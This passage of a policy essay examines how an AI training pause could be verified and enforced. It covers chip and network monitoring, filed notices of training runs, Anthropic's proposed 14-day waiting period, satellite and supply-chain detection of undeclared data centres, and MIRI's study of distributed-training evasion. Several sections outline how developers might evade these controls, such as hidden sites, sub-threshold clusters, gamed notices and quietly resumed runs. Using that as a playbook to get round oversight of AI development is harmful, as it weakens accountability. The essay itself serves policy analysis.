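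An unexplained 8 per cent is therefore a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues propose first asking the developer for clarification, then investigating particular jobs or buildings, and only later demanding that clusters stop or imposing partial penalties.

### Checking chips, networks and buildings

The accounts can be no more reliable than the declarations they are based on. Baker and colleagues' main technical checks work inside the chips, on the cables between them, and on the buildings' power supply.

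Secure boot is a chip security feature meant to let only approved system software run. That software could sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced which model. This would give the auditor the clearest view, but individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. Flaws built into a chip often can't be fixed afterwards, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

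Devices on a data centre's network cables could copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange. An auditor would compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. These devices could be added to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. None of the devices can read encrypted traffic unless the developer shares the key.

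Power meters on the servers could count the hours that chips were active, but whether they can also recognise training is a separate problem. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. To check that the declared work happened, the auditor could rerun randomly chosen parts of it on a separate cluster that both sides had secured. Minimising measurement error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors for a large agreement. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

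Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers improve them substantially. Staff reports and interviews can be used sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks these might even be enough for domestic rules if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have resident auditors as well.

A pause also needs less checking than a full set of AI rules. Baker and colleagues note that if the rule forbids only training, the auditor can establish how much compute went to development and examine that part, without confirming which customer received which answer. A developer could also connect its chips in small fixed groups that are impractical for large-scale training. The auditor would then check the wiring and watch for tampering, which is much easier than interpreting every job.

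### Notice of a start, a halt and a restart

A verifier needs to know a developer's earlier plan to tell whether the developer has sped up or postponed training. Limits on compute would not reveal that plan, but a notice before each large run could. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of enforcement proposals, four of which include approval by an authority before training. Their categories don't include notices of a halt or restart.

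Suppose a law required 30 days' notice of any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, giving the start date, the number of chips and the total compute. The verifier would then have the plan on file before anything changed. If Anthropic had filed a notice in October for a November start and later amended it to January, the filings would show that the date had moved. A developer that switched chips from customers to a new run of that size without notice would be breaking the law, even if nobody established who had ordered the switch.

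Developers could game such a rule by filing for the earliest date and largest run they could imagine. They would then never appear to accelerate, and every ordinary delay would look like a pause. Requiring the notice to identify the chips already booked for the run would make this harder, particularly if a resident evaluator could compare the notice with the developer's internal schedule.

A halt notice would need a waiting time, perhaps three days without progress, so that companies didn't have to report every minor hardware failure. The notice could name the run, state whether the company meant to resume it and under what condition, and include a digital fingerprint of the saved model, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. To resume, the company would file a restart notice and show that the run continued from the same saved copy. OpenAI's restart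 in October 2026 stayed private for about three weeks, which a one-day deadline would have prevented.

Filing a notice wouldn't prove what a company's leaders intended. A company could declare that it had ended a training run, keep a copy of the model, and quietly resume later. But it would then have made a false statement or broken its declaration, whereas today it can change its mind without telling anyone.

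The threshold would determine which pauses the notices covered. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a manageable number of notices, since Epoch AI projects about 30 models of that size by the start of 2027. But it might miss smaller RL runs, and most of the pauses disclosed in 2026 concerned RL. A lower limit would cover more of these runs but would also require many more filings about routine research.

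The IAEA's modified Code 3.1 requires a state to report a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, but the state and the agency can dispute the date of that decision, as Iran and the IAEA did over Fordow. The start of an AI training run is easier to check because job logs and chip records show the date. A report on a planned AI data centre would warn of new capacity, and a notice at the start of a training run would show how the developer meant to use it.

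### Fourteen days, or ninety

A waiting period takes effect when training ends. In his November essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow the loop in which each AI model helps build the next. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches reports that he also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

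The fourteen-day period starts when training ends, which can be a matter of judgement. The promise also leaves open whether researchers could use an almost finished copy of the model before training ends. A fixed event, such as the first time a model scores above a set threshold on an internal test, would give the auditor a clearer starting date.

The exemption is harder to police. Anthropic may use the new model immediately for alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge the boundary, but according to Tech Trenches it doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic could answer it fairly easily by giving its resident evaluators a list of every internal job that used the new model during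 the wait. Judging only those jobs would be far less work than monitoring all the company's research.

Others object that the 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and considers a scenario in which runaway self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, and the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would delay it much longer. Longer waits need the same logs, so they would add little to an auditor's daily work, but they would give companies more reason to cheat.

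Even if outsiders could observe a waiting period perfectly, they would learn only that researchers left one model alone. The company could still spend that time buying chips, preparing data or using its older models to train another one.

### Sites that nobody has declared

All these rules assume that the auditor knows where the chips are. For sites outside the system, Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The researchers can't rule out actively hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

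At 50 per cent efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days and 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks, but would need more than three years for a training run of Grok 4's size. A hidden site of this size, near the limit of detection, could therefore quickly break an agreement with a strict compute limit but could not keep up with the frontier of 2026.

Searching for buildings is probably the weakest way to find such a site. Tracking chips from the factory is more promising because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that ASML in the Netherlands makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, and three companies supply the fast memory. If inspectors tracked every new chip to a registered data centre, they would only have to search for chips sold before the agreement began.

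A developer might also spread one run over many small sites. MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether someone could evade this rule with groups of chips below the limit. The paper simulates such training by extrapolating from published experiments, and concludes that the original rule left a gap. MIRI then added a limit on the chips' total memory. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

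A cheater would then need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI expects that at least one person would talk, or that an inspection of one site would lead to the others. Its proposed agreement would let the US and China request inspections of suspicious places and inspect others at random. The random inspections are a sensible addition because nobody has to make an accusation first. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections do require an accusation, and governments have never used them.

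But these results come from a simulator. MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be found, but that conclusion depends on other parts of the agreement working. A government that ran the secret project itself could choose the technicians and punish anyone who talked.

### Can anyone enforce a pause?

MIRI thinks that governments could enforce a long international halt if they tracked chips closely enough. The AI Futures Project argues that the US could require its own companies to slow down now, with essentially no further preparation. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that inspectors could control the chips they know about. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a data centre or halt chip production at the few factories that matter.

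*Is a pause enforceable?* identifies chips that inspectors don't know about as the difficulty. It concludes that a pause looks enforceable as long as a dangerous run needs more than about 10,000 H100s, assuming nobody actively hides the site. That threshold will become less useful over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability and better chips fit more compute into a small building. It also rests on a single study of satellite images. The study's software missed four data centres, all below 10 MW, which is very little evidence for drawing a line at that size.

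MIRI disagrees with Koopmanschap and Barten less than their conclusions suggest. Both rely on finding most existing chips at the start and tracking new ones. They differ mainly on how confident to be about the chips that aren't found and the loyalty of the people running them. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to watch the frontier while others prepare defences. If they are right, a pause of a year or two is much more realistic to enforce than a permanent ban.

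Finding a violation doesn't stop it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that verification of export controls has to lead to an investigation and then to a penalty. A pause between rival powers therefore needs someone willing to punish the US or China.

Politics may be the larger obstacle now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a slowdown as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to thezvi, partly because authoritarian states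 might get ahead. Better verification could weaken that objection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

The burden would vary greatly with the rule. A developer that had to serve customers with all its chips would keep its income but lose its research. The AI Futures Project thinks that in an international pause agreed in a hurry, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips, because inspectors would not yet have a reliable way to check what the chips were doing. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can afford tests, evaluators and long waits, but that they are a heavy burden for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. A threshold high enough to exempt most newcomers would help, though not those closest to catching up.

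The risks of intrusion and misuse of power are harder to avoid through trade-offs. Inspectors who can see every job might learn trade secrets or read customers' conversations. Half the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a kill switch, which would let an authority disable chips remotely. The authority could use it against a company it disliked or a country it wanted to coerce. Tech Trenches reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson already considers Amodei's September plan mostly a way to establish political control of AI.

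To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large amounts of compute, have both sides inspect the monitoring devices, and require several parties to approve any shutdown. Requiring several approvals protects a developer from one hostile government, but it also gives each party a chance to block action against an ally. A system that only counts chip-hours and reports the total would be much harder to abuse, and would leave shutdown decisions to people who have to defend them in public.
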